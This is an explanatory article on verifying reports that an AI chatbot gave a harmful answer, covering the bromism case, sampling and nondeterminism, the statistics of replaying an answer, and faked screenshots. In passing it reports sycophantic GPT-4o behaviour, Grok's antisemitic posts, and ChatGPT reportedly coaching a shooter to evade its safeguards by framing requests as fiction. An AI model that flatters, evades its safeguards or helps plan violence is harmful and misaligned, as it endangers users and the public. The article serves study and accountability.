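# How to establish that an AI system produced a reported harmful output

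## What must be shown when someone reports a harmful AI answer?

Generative AI systems, such as OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT, produce text, images or actions on request. People have reported answers that gave dangerous medical advice or helped someone plan violence. They take these reports to doctors, newspapers, public databases and courts, and whoever receives one must decide how far to believe it. A chatbot's answer is harder to examine than a faulty appliance because it is partly random, depends on what the person typed earlier, and often cannot be reproduced.

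*A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who came to an emergency department because he thought his neighbor was poisoning him. His blood chloride appeared far too high, but other readings did not fit, and his doctors came to suspect bromide, a related substance that registers as chloride on the usual test. Too much bromide causes bromism, a poisoning that can bring on psychosis. Within a day he was hallucinating and had tried to escape, and the hospital held him involuntarily. As he recovered, he said he had read that table salt (sodium chloride) was bad for him and had decided to cut out chloride as a personal experiment. For three months he had used sodium bromide instead, which he bought online after consulting ChatGPT.

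A dedicated test found 1,700 milligrams of bromide per liter in the patient's blood, against a reference range of 0.9 to 7.3. The doctors had no comparable evidence of the conversation because they had no access to his chat log. They could say only that he had used version 3.5 or 4.0, and they wrote that they would "never be able to know with certainty" what he had read. When they asked ChatGPT 3.5 themselves what could replace chloride, the answer included bromide and a note that context matters, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know.

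### Four links in one claim

The story that ChatGPT's advice poisoned a man combines four claims: the record of the conversation is genuine, ChatGPT produced the words, the conversation ran as the person describes it, and the words contributed to the harm. Evidence for one claim may give very little support to the others.

The record may be a screenshot, an exported file or the copy that the provider (the company running the system) keeps in its logs. In the bromism case the doctors had none of these. They had the memory of a man recovering from psychosis, who was recalling something he had read months earlier and who had reported on arrival that he took no medications or supplements. He may well have remembered the gist correctly, but he is less likely to have remembered the exact wording, which matters a lot here. A missing record does not make a report false, but it means that testimony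 has to establish the other three links.

Origin means whether the named system produced the reported output, that is, the text, image or action it returned on that one occasion. A genuine record does not always settle this, since a person can take an unedited screenshot of an app that runs another company's model under a familiar name. The doctors could not establish origin, though their own query made the man's account more believable. How much such a repetition proves is a separate question.

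A report must also show the context, which is everything the model had been given when it answered, including the request and the earlier messages. At least three conversations would fit what the man told his doctors. He may have asked what to eat in place of salt and received bromide as the answer. He may have asked a bare chemistry question, as the doctors later did, and applied the answer to his diet himself. Or the answer may have offered bromide for cleaning only, and he overlooked the qualification. How much ChatGPT is to blame depends a good deal on which of these took place. Eichenberger and colleagues write that ChatGPT's answer presented bromide as a possible substitute for chloride, "though likely for other purposes, such as cleaning". It is unclear whether that qualification was in ChatGPT's answer or is the doctors' guess. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and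 ended up with dangerous 'bromism' syndrome* (2025) presents it as the doctors' own comment.

The doctors had very strong evidence that bromide made the man ill, but weak evidence that ChatGPT led him to eat it. His blood bromide level was some 230 times the top of the normal range, his symptoms matched, and he improved over three weeks as his blood chemistry returned to normal. The only evidence that ChatGPT's words made him eat bromide is his own account. By that account, he already meant to give up chloride, and the idea of using bromide as table salt exists outside chatbots. *Bromide of Sodium*, a medical note from 1871, reported a New York doctor's view that the substance tastes much like common salt and can replace it in food.

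The medical evidence can also be the weak part of a case. In October 2026 the parents of Bowen Wan sued OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT had helped their daughter come off her epilepsy medicine, from 400 milligrams a day to zero, before she died. A perfect transcript would not show whether the withdrawal contributed to her death, and EconoTimes' *Parents Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Helped Daughter Stop Epilepsy Drug* (2026) noted that no court has yet tested this.

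Doubts about the origin, context and contribution add up. Suppose an assessor is 90 percent sure of the origin, 90 percent sure of the context if the origin holds, and 90 percent sure of the contribution if both hold. The assessor should then be only about 73 percent sure of the whole claim, since 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729.

### How a language model produces an answer

The doctors could not recover the lost answer by asking again because a language model generates each answer through random draws instead of retrieving a stored one. The model is a very large mathematical function that engineers have fitted to enormous amounts of writing. Given some text, it assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that might come next. The software draws one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and runs the function again on the longer text. It repeats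 this until it draws a token that marks the end.

A setting called temperature controls how adventurous the draw is. Davis, Van Bulck and colleagues, in *The Temperature Feature of ChatGPT* (2024), present it to clinical researchers as a way of modifying the system's creativity. If $p_i$ is the model's ordinary probability for token $i$, then at temperature $T$ the software draws that token with probability

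$$p_i(T)=\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}$$

In an invented example, a model might follow the words "chloride can give way to" with "sulfate" at 80 percent probability, "iodide" at 15 percent and "bromide" at 5 percent. At temperature 1, "bromide" comes up once in 20 draws. A temperature of 0.5 makes the likely words even likelier, and "bromide" comes up about once in 270 draws. At temperature 2, it comes up about once in seven. Once "bromide" is in the text, the model uses it in computing all later probabilities, so the rest of the answer will probably be about bromide.

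Two people can therefore ask the same question in the same minute and get different advice. A long answer will almost never recur word for word. If each of 200 tokens had a probability of 0.8 when the software drew it, the chance of drawing the same 200 again is 0.8 to the power of 200, or about 4 in 10²⁰. The same gist recurs far more often because many wordings share it. Engineers can fix the draws in advance with a number called the random seed, but someone chatting on a phone never sees it.

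The context varies too, and much of it is hidden from the user. Before the user types anything, the model has usually received instructions from the provider, often called the system prompt, that the user can't see. It may also receive notes the system stored about the user from earlier conversations and documents a search tool has just fetched. The same question therefore reaches the model with different context for different people, which is what Eichenberger and colleagues meant when they wrote that responses "build from previous inputs".

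Journalists saw this variation when they tested the bromide question in August 2025. Futurism's *Bro Moment* (2025) reports that the news site 404 Media asked ChatGPT what could replace chloride, and ChatGPT suggested sodium bromide, asking for more context but giving no warning. *After using ChatGPT, man swaps his salt for sodium bromide* (2025) describes another test that month, in which ChatGPT listed bromide only as a replacement for chlorine-based cleaning or disinfecting agents and mentioned hot tubs. That second answer would have given a reader little reason to put bromide on food.

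### The model and the deployed system

A user of ChatGPT or Grok interacts with a deployed system, which consists of the model and its hidden instructions, filters, memory, search tools and settings at that moment. The European Union's AI Act also distinguishes models from systems. According to a recital reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, models "do not constitute AI systems on their own" and need further components, such as a user interface. This distinction matters legally because, as *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) points out, such laws seek to give model providers and system providers different obligations.

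It also determines what an investigator should test. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, posted antisemitic remarks on the social network X and called itself "MechaHitler". The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI company xAI apologizes "deeply" for Grok's "horrific behavior"* (2025) reports that the company blamed an outdated instruction in the system prompt, which had led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts around it, and said the underlying model was not at fault. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) quotes xAI as saying that the change took effect at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on July 7 and that it had since removed the code. If that account is right, someone who tested the model without the system prompt, or tested Grok itself a few weeks later, could have found nothing wrong, and that would not have been a reason to doubt the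 reports. But the account rests on xAI's description of its own records. The company published its new system prompt, which tells outsiders much less about the faulty version than about the repaired one.

Providers also use the distinction to defend themselves. In early 2024 the news organization Proof News tested how several AI models answered questions about voting. Fortune (2024) reported that a Meta spokesman, Daniel Roberts, called the findings "meaningless" because they did not mirror what people typically experience with a chatbot. Roberts told Proof News that Llama 2, which the testers had used, was a model for developers (*Seeking Reliable Election Information?*, 2024). Meta had put the same questions to Meta AI, its public product, and most of those answers sent users to official sources. Both sides could be right, since they were describing different deployed systems. But Roberts's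 objection is limited, because the public also uses the developer version. *Leading AI Companies OpenAI and Anthropic Are Not Keeping Their Election Promises* (2024), a Proof News follow-up, explains that developers build apps on developer interfaces. People who use those apps reach the model under other names and perhaps without Meta AI's safeguards.

### Who makes such claims, and what each party can see

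| Party | Usual role | What it can normally see |
|---|---|---|
| User | Makes the report | Own screen and saved chats; no hidden instructions, settings or seed |
| Family | Reports for someone who is ill or dead | Whatever devices and accounts it can open |
| Journalists and researchers | Publish and test claims | Material from sources, and fresh answers from today's system |
| Provider | Confirms, disputes or declines to comment | Logs, hidden instructions and settings, for as long as it keeps them |
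| Database editors | Collect and label reports | Published accounts |
| Regulators and state lawyers | Investigate or sue | What the law lets them demand |
| Courts | Decide disputes | What the parties file or must hand over |

The party accused in a report is usually the one best placed to check it. When Live Science asked OpenAI about the bromism case in 2025, a spokesperson neither confirmed nor denied the output, but pointed to the terms of use, which tell customers not to rely on ChatGPT in place of professional advice. Editors of the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported AI harms, had only published accounts to work from. They titled the case "ChatGPT Reportedly Suggests Sodium Bromide as Chloride Substitute, Leading to Bromism and Hospitalization". The title presents the suggestion as reported but states as fact that it led to the illness, although that link is no better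 documented.

Claims now also come from people who were never in the conversation. In 2026 a mother sued OpenAI over her daughter's death (CBS News, *She confided in ChatGPT the night of her suicide*, 2026), and eight US states brought their own suits (Open Magazine, *When ChatGPT Becomes a Confidant*, 2026).

Access to the evidence was especially unequal after the shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, where an 18-year-old killed eight people in February 2026. Survivors, families and the provincial government sued OpenAI for negligence. For months the public knew about the shooter's conversations with ChatGPT mainly through the press, including two articles in *Mother Jones*, one of which quoted unnamed sources. OpenAI had the logs and fought in court to keep them sealed. On December 3, 2026, a federal judge in California ordered the logs released on December 8, except for passages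 about weapons and explosives, as The Canadian Press reported in *U.S. judge orders release of Tumbler Ridge shooter's ChatGPT conversations* (2026).

Once the logs are available, the parties may still dispute the context of the output and what the user and the system each contributed to it. Steering a system toward a harmful output, whether by repeated attempts, special instructions or planted text, is known as elicitation, and a provider can fairly argue that an elicited answer differs from an answer to an ordinary question. That defense is weaker if the system supplied the method. One of the magazine's articles described ChatGPT advising the shooter on how to get around its safeguards by presenting mass shooting scenarios as fiction. The full sequence of messages is needed to show whether the user or the system led the exchange in that direction.

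### Two ways to be wrong

Someone judging a report can accept a false one or dismiss a true one. A fabricated screenshot can cause the first error, but a false claim can also develop from an honest report without anyone lying. Eichenberger and colleagues never wrote that ChatGPT had said it was safe to replace chloride with bromide. Within days of their publication, Gizmodo (2025) reported that the man was "apparently told that chloride could be safely swapped with bromide". A year later, Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma* (2026) stated outright that the chatbot had suggested the swap, and added that the doctors had asked it about removing chloride from the diet. The question in the doctors' paper does not mention diet. By then, the man's conversation read like an established fact, although nobody else had seen it, and the doctors' test read like a close repetition of it.

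Accepting a false report can lead people to blame a company unfairly. It also makes engineers search for a fault that does not exist, or search the model when an instruction caused the problem. After a well-publicized report is discredited, the next person with a true story and no transcript will find it harder to be believed.

Dismissing a true report leaves the injured person without redress and others who ask similar questions exposed to the same hazard. This error is more likely in some cases than others, because a person in a psychotic episode is unlikely to be saving evidence, and a dead user cannot explain what the missing messages contained. Rejecting every report that lacks a log would favor the provider, which usually holds the log, in the cases where the harm is worst.

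How sure one needs to be depends on what one is about to do. Let $a$ be the cost of acting on a false report and $d$ the cost of ignoring a true one. Acting is the better choice when the probability that the report is true exceeds

$$\frac{a}{a+d}$$

If ignoring a true report would do nine times as much harm as acting on a false one, a 10 percent probability that the report is true is enough to justify acting. If acting on a false report would do nine times as much harm as ignoring a true one, the probability must be 90 percent. Eichenberger and colleagues asked clinicians to consider where their patients get health information. That takes a question or two during a consultation, and the bromism case justifies it even if one doubts half of what the man remembered. Ordering OpenAI to pay him damages would require much more evidence than his doctors had.

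## What does it prove if an answer can or cannot be reproduced?

When someone reports a harmful answer, the obvious check is a replay, which means running the same request again to see whether the same or a similar output comes back. The doctors in the bromism case tried this, and so did journalists. A successful replay shows that the system can produce such an output, but not that it did so for the person who complained. A failed replay shows that the output is uncommon on the system as it runs today. How much that counts against the report depends on the number of attempts and on what has changed since the original answer.

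### Why the same request brings different answers

Random sampling is the most familiar reason that identical requests get different answers. Setting the temperature to zero removes it, because the software then always takes the most probable token, but the answers often still differ. In 2025 Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab sent one request 1,000 times at temperature zero to Qwen-3-235B, a large Chinese model, and got 80 different answers. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites this result to explain why it is hard to check an AI provider's work by repeating it.

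Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* explains how rounding can cause a model to give different answers to the same prompt. Computers keep only a fixed number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. With three significant digits, 1,000 plus 4 is still 1,000, because 1,004 rounds down, and adding another 4 changes nothing. If the computer adds the two 4s first, the total is 1,008, which rounds up to 1,010. A server processes many users' requests together in a batch, and the size of the batch affects the order of the additions. A user's answer can therefore depend on how many other requests the service is handling. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a rounding difference can change which one ranks higher, and the model then builds the rest of the answer on a different token.

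Engineers can prevent this, but the model then runs more slowly. According to a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, also titled *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, the lab's corrected software gave the same answer every time, but one task took 42 seconds instead of 26. LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) describes adding the same correction to SGLang, a program for running language models. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that changing the number or type of chips can also change the answers significantly. The effect was largest in reasoning models, which write out long intermediate steps before they answer, so an early rounding difference has more steps over which to grow.

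Some large models also divide their network into sub-networks, or experts, and send each token to only a few of them. Each expert has limited capacity, so which experts handle a token can depend on what other people's requests contain, as Karvonen and colleagues note. Rounding and expert routing probably do not often turn a sensible answer into a dangerous one. Mainly, they can prevent even a provider that has the complete request from reproducing an answer exactly, although knowing the random seed brings the result much closer.

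Changes to the deployed system probably matter more for most reports. On April 25, 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users, validate their doubts and urge impulsive actions. The company began to withdraw the update three days later, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). Someone who received a reckless answer on April 26 and tried to repeat it in mid-May would have been using a different model under the same name. A model's name is generally a poor guide to its version. Willison (2025), a programmer who writes about language models, noted that the GPT-4o in ChatGPT had by then gone through five major updates. Engadget reported that the faulty Grok update of July 2025 was live for only 16 hours.

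A service can also malfunction for some users while the model itself stays the same. In *Model output quality* (September 2025), Anthropic announced that it had found the causes of a decline in output quality reported by users of its chatbot Claude. One bug affected a small percentage of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 from August 5 to September 4, with more requests affected in the last week, according to the company's notice as quoted by Willison (2025). Karvonen and colleagues describe a fault at Anthropic that stopped the software from selecting the most probable tokens, so some people who wrote in English got Thai or Chinese characters back. When a bug affects only a small share of requests, a user may well be unable to reproduce the error a minute later, and nobody can reproduce it once the bug is fixed.

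Whether an answer can be reproduced can also depend on which company runs the model. Karvonen and colleagues cite tests of Kimi K2, an open model that many companies offer. Some companies' versions were only 61 to 72 percent similar to a reference version on a rough measure of how they used software tools.

The hidden parts of the context vary too. They may include stored memories, search results, the user's location and standing instructions that the user wrote months ago. An investigator who types the same question into a new account repeats only the visible part. Whether the model searches the web can also vary. Anthropic reported in 2026 that two of its Claude models searched the web for 92 and 95 percent of test questions about the US midterm elections. They answered the rest from what they had learned in training, which may have been out of date.

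Small changes in a question's wording can greatly change how likely a model is to answer it harmfully. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) used an AI model to rephrase 309 harmful questions 25 times each, without any attempt at trickery, and estimated how often each version would get a harmful answer. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model from Meta, had about a 1 in 8 million chance of harmfully answering a question that asked for the best way to spread xenophobic attitudes. When the question asked instead for "the leading method to encourage xenophobic stances", the chance was 28 percent. That was the worst of the 25 rewordings, so a typical one changes the risk less, and the models in the study were far smaller than those behind commercial chatbots. Still, a person who remembers only roughly what they typed may be giving the investigator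 a question with a very different risk. Stored memories and search results change the context more than a paraphrase does, and could plausibly have effects as large.

### How much a failed replay counts against a report

Let $p$ be the chance that a single run produces the reported output. If the runs are independent, the chance that $n$ replays all miss it is

$$(1-p)^n$$

If the probability $p$ that a replay produces the output is 1 in 1,000, there is about a 90 percent chance (0.999¹⁰⁰) that none of 100 replays will produce it. An investigator needs about 3,000 replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing the output at least once.

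Usually nobody knows $p$, so the investigator has to infer its likely range from a run of failures. Under a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, an investigator who sees $n$ failures and no successes can be 95 percent confident that $p$ is below about $3/n$. The rule comes from using the formula above to find the value of $p$ that would make $n$ straight failures only 5 percent likely. Solving $(1-p)^n = 0.05$ gives roughly $3/n$, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3.

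| Replays, all failed | Chance of this if the output occurs once in 1,000 runs | Highest rate the failures leave plausible |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | about 1 in 4 |
| 100 | 90% | about 1 in 33 |
| 1,000 | 37% | about 1 in 333 |
| 3,000 | 5% | about 1 in 1,000 |

Ten failed attempts to reproduce an output can't rule out one that a quarter of users would get, and most people probably try fewer than ten times before they decide that a screenshot is fake.

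An assessor can weigh a failed replay against other evidence by using a likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the report is true divided by its probability if the report is false. Suppose that the system gives the reported output once in 1,000 runs if the report is true, and never if it is false. Then the probability of 100 failures is 0.90 if the report is true and 1 if it is false, so the likelihood ratio is 0.90. The assessor multiplies the prior odds that the report is true by this ratio. Someone who was 50 percent sure of the report beforehand should now be about 47 percent sure. After 3,000 failures the ratio is 0.05, and the same person should be less than 5 percent sure.

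That last figure depends on guessing $p$ correctly. Suppose the assessor thinks that, if the report is true, the output is equally likely to be common (1 run in 10) or rare (1 run in 10,000). The likelihood ratio is then the average of the two cases. A hundred failures lower it to 0.50, because they almost rule out the common case. Going on to 3,000 lowers it only to 0.37, so an outsider would pay for 2,900 more runs and gain little evidence.

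There is also a floor that no number of runs can get below. Let $f$ be the chance that the replay matches the original conditions in every respect that mattered: the same update, the same hidden instructions, the same memories. If the conditions differ, assume that the replays would have failed anyway. The likelihood ratio is then

$$(1-f)+f(1-p)^n$$

With $f$ at 60 percent, the ratio can't fall below 0.4 even after a million failures, so an assessor who initially gave the report a 50 percent chance of being true should still give it about 29 percent. An investigator testing a chatbot months after the event will therefore often learn more by finding out what has changed than by doing further runs.

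### Rare outputs in a large service

If a provider's own tests never showed the kind of answer reported, that is weak evidence against the report when the service is very large. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of more than 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. If each message had a one-in-a-million chance of a certain kind of bad answer, there would be about 2,500 such answers a day. Most messages are not about anything dangerous, but even if only one in 1,000 raised the relevant subject, there would be 2.5 million chances and two or three bad answers a day. An investigator would need about 3 million replays for a 95 percent chance of seeing one.

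Reported outputs are also disproportionately rare ones. People seldom report sensible answers, so the outputs that reach journalists and databases are selected from billions for their strangeness, and a few replays prove least about outputs like these.

Angell and colleagues measured how much a single test can miss. They put 313 harmful questions, such as how to write a deceptive email that gets people to reveal their banking details, to five open models. When they took one answer per question at temperature zero, Llama-3.1-8B answered 1.6 percent of the questions harmfully. When they drew 10,000 random answers to each question, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74 percent of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the most cautious of the five, the share rose from 0.3 to 17.9 percent. These questions asked for harmful material, so the experiment measures how often models fail to refuse such requests.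 It does not measure how often they give harmful answers to ordinary medical questions.

Drawing 10,000 answers to every question takes a lot of computation, and rarer outputs require even more runs. An output with probability $p$ appears on average once in every $1/p$ ordinary runs (*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, 2026). *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) describes plain repetition as infeasible for probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate such probabilities from far fewer runs.

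Angell and colleagues make an unsafe copy of the model by altering its internal calculations, so that harmful answers become common, and then correct for the alteration. If $x_1,\dots,x_n$ are the copy's answers, $h_i$ is 1 when answer $x_i$ is harmful and 0 otherwise, and $P$ and $Q$ are the probabilities that the original and the copy assign to an answer, then the estimate is

$$\hat p=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}h_i\,\frac{P(x_i)}{Q(x_i)}$$

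Suppose half of the copy's answers are harmful, and the original model is 5,000 times less likely to give each of them. The original would then give a harmful answer about once in 10,000 runs. In the team's tests, 500 runs were enough to estimate probabilities of about that size.

Liu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. Their software pauses it partway through many answers, makes extra copies of those that seem to be heading towards the harmful output, and drops some of the rest. Each copy gets a smaller weight to keep the total correct. For example, if one of 100 half-written answers looks dangerous, the software might continue it ten times and count each continuation as a thousandth of the total instead of a hundredth.

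*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong et al., 2025) examines how a provider can use a small test before release to estimate the worst risk among the many requests a model will later receive. It finds that the highest risks in a set of requests grow in a regular way as the set gets larger, so the provider can extrapolate from a small sample. When 900 requests were used to predict the risk among 90,000, 86 percent of the misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the actual risk. That is accurate enough to warn a provider but far too rough to settle a dispute about one conversation.

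These methods would help an assessor estimate $p$ and judge whether a run of failed replays is useful evidence. But the first two need access to the model's internal workings, which outsiders don't have for ChatGPT or Claude. A provider could use them to examine a serious report, while the person who made the report has to try to reproduce the output by asking the chatbot repeatedly.

### What a successful replay adds

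A successful replay deserves the same treatment as a failed one. Its likelihood ratio is the chance of the replay succeeding if the report is true, divided by the chance of it succeeding if the report is false. People easily forget that a replay can succeed even if the report is false. A person can invent a story that happens to match what the system would have said, or ask the chatbot first and build the story around its answer.

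Suppose someone reports that a chatbot gave a particular wrong telephone number for a poison control center, and an investigator asks the chatbot and gets the same wrong number. Because a telephone number is so specific, this match would be very unlikely if the report were false, unless the person had copied the number from the chatbot on some other occasion. If the chance of a match is 50 percent when the report is true and 0.1 percent when it is false, the likelihood ratio is 500, which is strong evidence for the report.

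The bromism doctors' replay is much less informative. Bromide is a close chemical relative of chloride, so a chatbot asked only what can replace chloride will probably mention it, whatever happened to this patient. If the chance of getting bromide were 90 percent given that the man's account is true and 60 percent given that it is not, the likelihood ratio would be 1.5. An assessor who was 50 percent sure of his account before the replay should then be 60 percent sure afterwards. These figures are guesses, but the ratio can't be large when many people would get the same output.

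The doctors' test may also have differed from the man's original exchange with ChatGPT. According to *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence*, he was apparently considering how to remove chloride from his diet, which the doctors didn't mention in their question. He may also have used a different version of ChatGPT. The doctors do not state how many times they asked. Their test does establish that the chatbot could give such an answer to the question without the dietary context.

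Replaying a chatbot exchange is somewhat like giving a patient a drug again to see whether the reaction returns. The replay tests less, because it repeats the answer without repeating anything the person did after reading it.

### Google's advice to search again

In 2024, people were sharing screenshots of absurd or dangerous AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear above Google's search results. Google said many of the screenshots were fake, including some about leaving dogs in cars and smoking while pregnant. It recommended a replay test, encouraging anyone who came across the screenshots to "do a search themselves to check".

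In the same statement, Google acknowledged that other strange Overviews were real, including advice about gluing cheese to pizza, which online forums had led its system to produce. It also announced more than a dozen technical changes. The company had reduced its use of satire and forum posts, stopped showing Overviews for some kinds of search, and taken action against individual answers that broke its rules. A reader who ran the searches after these changes would probably have found neither the fakes, which Google's system had never produced, nor the real answers, which it had stopped producing. If a search fails to reproduce a fake every time and a repaired answer 95 percent of the time, the likelihood ratio of a failed search is 0.95, so the failure is almost no evidence that the answer was fake.

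If a second person searches and gets the same Overview, the screenshot is very likely genuine, or at least accurate. If the Overview doesn't appear, that is stronger evidence against the screenshot when the search is made within an hour of it than a week later. But a reader who follows Google's advice can't establish that an Overview "never appeared". Google made that claim itself, presumably from its own records, but did not explain how it had checked.

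The company added that it had found violations of its content policy on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries that produced an Overview. That rate still allows for as many as 140 violations in every billion such queries, which a few searches would almost certainly miss.

Companies fix answers while other people are still trying to verify them. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) reports that one company told the journalists it had already updated some of the answers, and that DuckDuckGo said it asks users to flag answers and fixes them "continuously". This helps later users, but a person who reports an error may be removing the best evidence for it. It makes sense to run the replays before reporting the error, provided that they take minutes and not weeks.

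### The dispute over election answers

A larger test raised questions about exactly what it had reproduced. The day before the US midterm elections, McQue (2026), in *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers. Their answers can mislead voters*, reported for the public broadcaster NPR on errors and voting advice from chatbots. Part of the story drew on a study for a nonprofit, Innovating for the Public Good, which describes the study's methods in *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (2026). The researchers took common questions from Google's autocomplete suggestions, put them word for word to seven AI products, and collected 151,872 answers about 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9 percent of the answers about how to vote were wrong or outdated. On such questions, Claude was wrong or outdated one time in three, Microsoft's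 Copilot one time in four and ChatGPT one time in ten.

Bot Mutiny's *AI Chatbots Gave Wrong Voting Info and Candidate Lists Before Midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic objected that the researchers had done part of the work through its developer interface, where some of Claude's safeguards may not have been active. The nonprofit replied that it had tested Claude through both the developer interface and the website and found the answers comparable.

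The objection is plausible. In 2024 Anthropic told Proof News that its election safeguards would reach the Claude chatbot first, and that it hoped to improve the developer version later. But Anthropic knows which safeguards run where, so "may not have been active" is a weak claim for it to make. It could have asked the chatbot on its own website the same questions and published the error rate. The nonprofit's internal comparison tests the objection directly, but outsiders can't judge it without the questions, dates and counts. Until one side publishes more, it seems fair to conclude that Claude gave many wrong answers in the test and that the rate for ordinary users of the website remains uncertain.

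NPR also ran its own test, which drew a different objection. Its reporters asked five chatbots for voting advice while posing as three New York voters, one liberal, one conservative and one independent. All five chatbots declined at first. The reporters then said they were in a hurry, and after two or three prompts every chatbot except Google's Gemini gave lists of candidates to the liberal and the conservative, but none gave one to the independent. OpenAI responded that an experiment designed to elicit a particular response "is not representative of how most voters use ChatGPT".

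That may be true, but it concerns how often such answers occur, and NPR had shown that they can occur. The amount of steering matters too. Saying that one is in a hurry is ordinary, unlike the elaborate tricks people use to defeat safeguards, and many real voters probably do it without meaning to test anything. Anthropic reported that in a sample from late September, about 0.01 percent of US conversations with Claude asked whom or what to vote for.

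Anyone who tries to repeat these tests will be testing different systems. Anthropic told NPR that it had recently updated Claude's default instructions on its website to handle requests for voting advice better. Even during its study, the nonprofit noticed that the chatbots cited social media, especially Instagram, much less in October than before.

Unlike single replays, surveys like this one estimate the error rate for a whole class of questions, which helps an assessor judge how surprising an individual report is. If Claude really gets one in three questions about voting rules wrong, it would be unsurprising for a voter to report that Claude gave a wrong registration deadline. An assessor could reasonably believe that voter without reproducing the same wrong date.

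### What a replay should record

Most of these arguments arose because somebody left out a detail that would have been easy to write down at the time. A replay that other people can use needs at least the following:

| Record | Reason |
|---|---|
| Date, time and exact version | The same product name covers many updates, and some faults last only hours |
| Interface: website, app, developer interface or another company's product | Safeguards and hidden instructions may differ |
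| Context: exact wording, language, earlier messages, memories, custom instructions, location, search on or off | Small differences can change the probability by orders of magnitude |
| Number of runs, including all failures | One success in 5 and one in 5,000 support very different conclusions |
| Scoring rule, written before the first run | Testers who want a success may otherwise count near misses |

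Language belongs on the list because the nonprofit found that 32 percent of voting questions asked in Spanish got a refusal, an error or no answer, compared with 14 percent of the same questions asked in English.

The scoring rule can change the result as much as anything in the system. In the same sample of answers about voting, the nonprofit counted 13.9 percent as wrong or outdated, but only 5.9 percent as likely to mislead a voter, for example into missing a deadline. Angell and colleagues had another AI model grade each answer from 0 to 1 and counted grades of 0.75 or more as harmful. They acknowledge that such graders make mistakes. For a single report, the rule should describe what made the output harmful. In the bromism case, an answer that mentions bromide for cleaning hot tubs should not count as reproducing the harmful output.

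The investigator should start a new conversation for every run, with the memory feature off unless the original user had it on. Otherwise earlier runs may influence later ones, in which case the runs are not independent and the formulas above do not apply. If the user did have stored memories, it is best to test in the user's own account, with permission, and to copy the memories out before the first run. It also helps to decide the number of runs in advance. Someone who keeps going until the output appears and then reports only that "it happened again" leaves out the most important figure, which is how many runs it took.

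Running a request with and without one piece of context can show whether that context contributed to the answer. If a chatbot gives the harmful answer in 40 of 200 runs when a certain stored memory is present and in 1 of 200 when it is absent, the memory is very probably part of the cause. A provider can test its hidden instructions the same way. Finding a cause is separate from establishing that the system produced the reported output, and it is useful to engineers even if the report is mistaken.

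For the bromism case, an investigator with access to the old versions of ChatGPT could ask each one 300 times what to eat in place of table salt and 300 times what can replace chloride. The investigator would then count the answers that suggest bromide and neither limit it to uses such as cleaning nor warn against eating it. If the first question produced no such answers, their true rate for that question would probably be below 1 percent. If the second produced 200, it would become more likely that the man had asked a chemistry question without mentioning food and applied the answer to his diet himself.

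## How far can screenshots, exports and shared links be trusted?

Replaying a conversation rarely settles whether a system gave a particular answer, so disputes often depend on whatever record the user kept. This is usually a screenshot, but it may also be a screen recording, a copy of the account's data, a link to the conversation, or traces on a phone or computer. Some of these are much easier to fake than others, and nearly all can leave out something important.

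### Screenshots and screen recordings

A screenshot shows what was on a screen at one moment, and faking one takes no photo-editing skill. Web browsers include a developer tool, often called Inspect Element, that lets anyone change the text of a page after it has loaded. The change affects only that person's copy of the page, but the new words appear in the site's own typeface and layout. A screenshot of the altered page is itself unedited, so an expert looking for signs of image editing will find none.

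A screenshot is still some evidence. Suppose someone who really received a harmful answer would save a screenshot half the time, and someone who invented the answer would fake one a quarter of the time. The likelihood ratio is then 2, and an assessor who was 50 percent sure of the report should become 67 percent sure. The chance that someone who invented an answer would also fake a screenshot depends heavily on who is reporting. A patient showing a phone to a doctor has much less reason to fake anything than an anonymous poster looking for attention on social media.

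How far a picture can be trusted also depends on who took it. SWGDE's *Best Practices for Mobile Device Forensic Analysis* allows forensic examiners to photograph an app's screen when their tools do not support the app. The examiner has the phone and can look at the rest of the conversation.

Reloading a page wipes out changes made with Inspect Element, so a screen recording is harder to fake if the user reloads the page on camera and then scrolls through the conversation from the first message. A small browser add-on can still reapply the changes after every reload, so the recording is not proof. A better check is for the user to sign in on the assessor's computer and open the conversation there.

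### The fake Google answers of May 2024

Google launched AI Overviews in the United States on May 14, 2024, and within about a week people were sharing screenshots of its mistakes. Some of the strangest were genuine. The advice to put glue in pizza sauce apparently came from an 11-year-old joke on Reddit, according to The New York Times' *Google's A.I. Search Errors Cause a Furor Online* (2024). The advice to eat rocks came from an article in the satirical newspaper The Onion. Google said that a geological software company had republished the article, and that hardly any other website addressed whether people should eat rocks.

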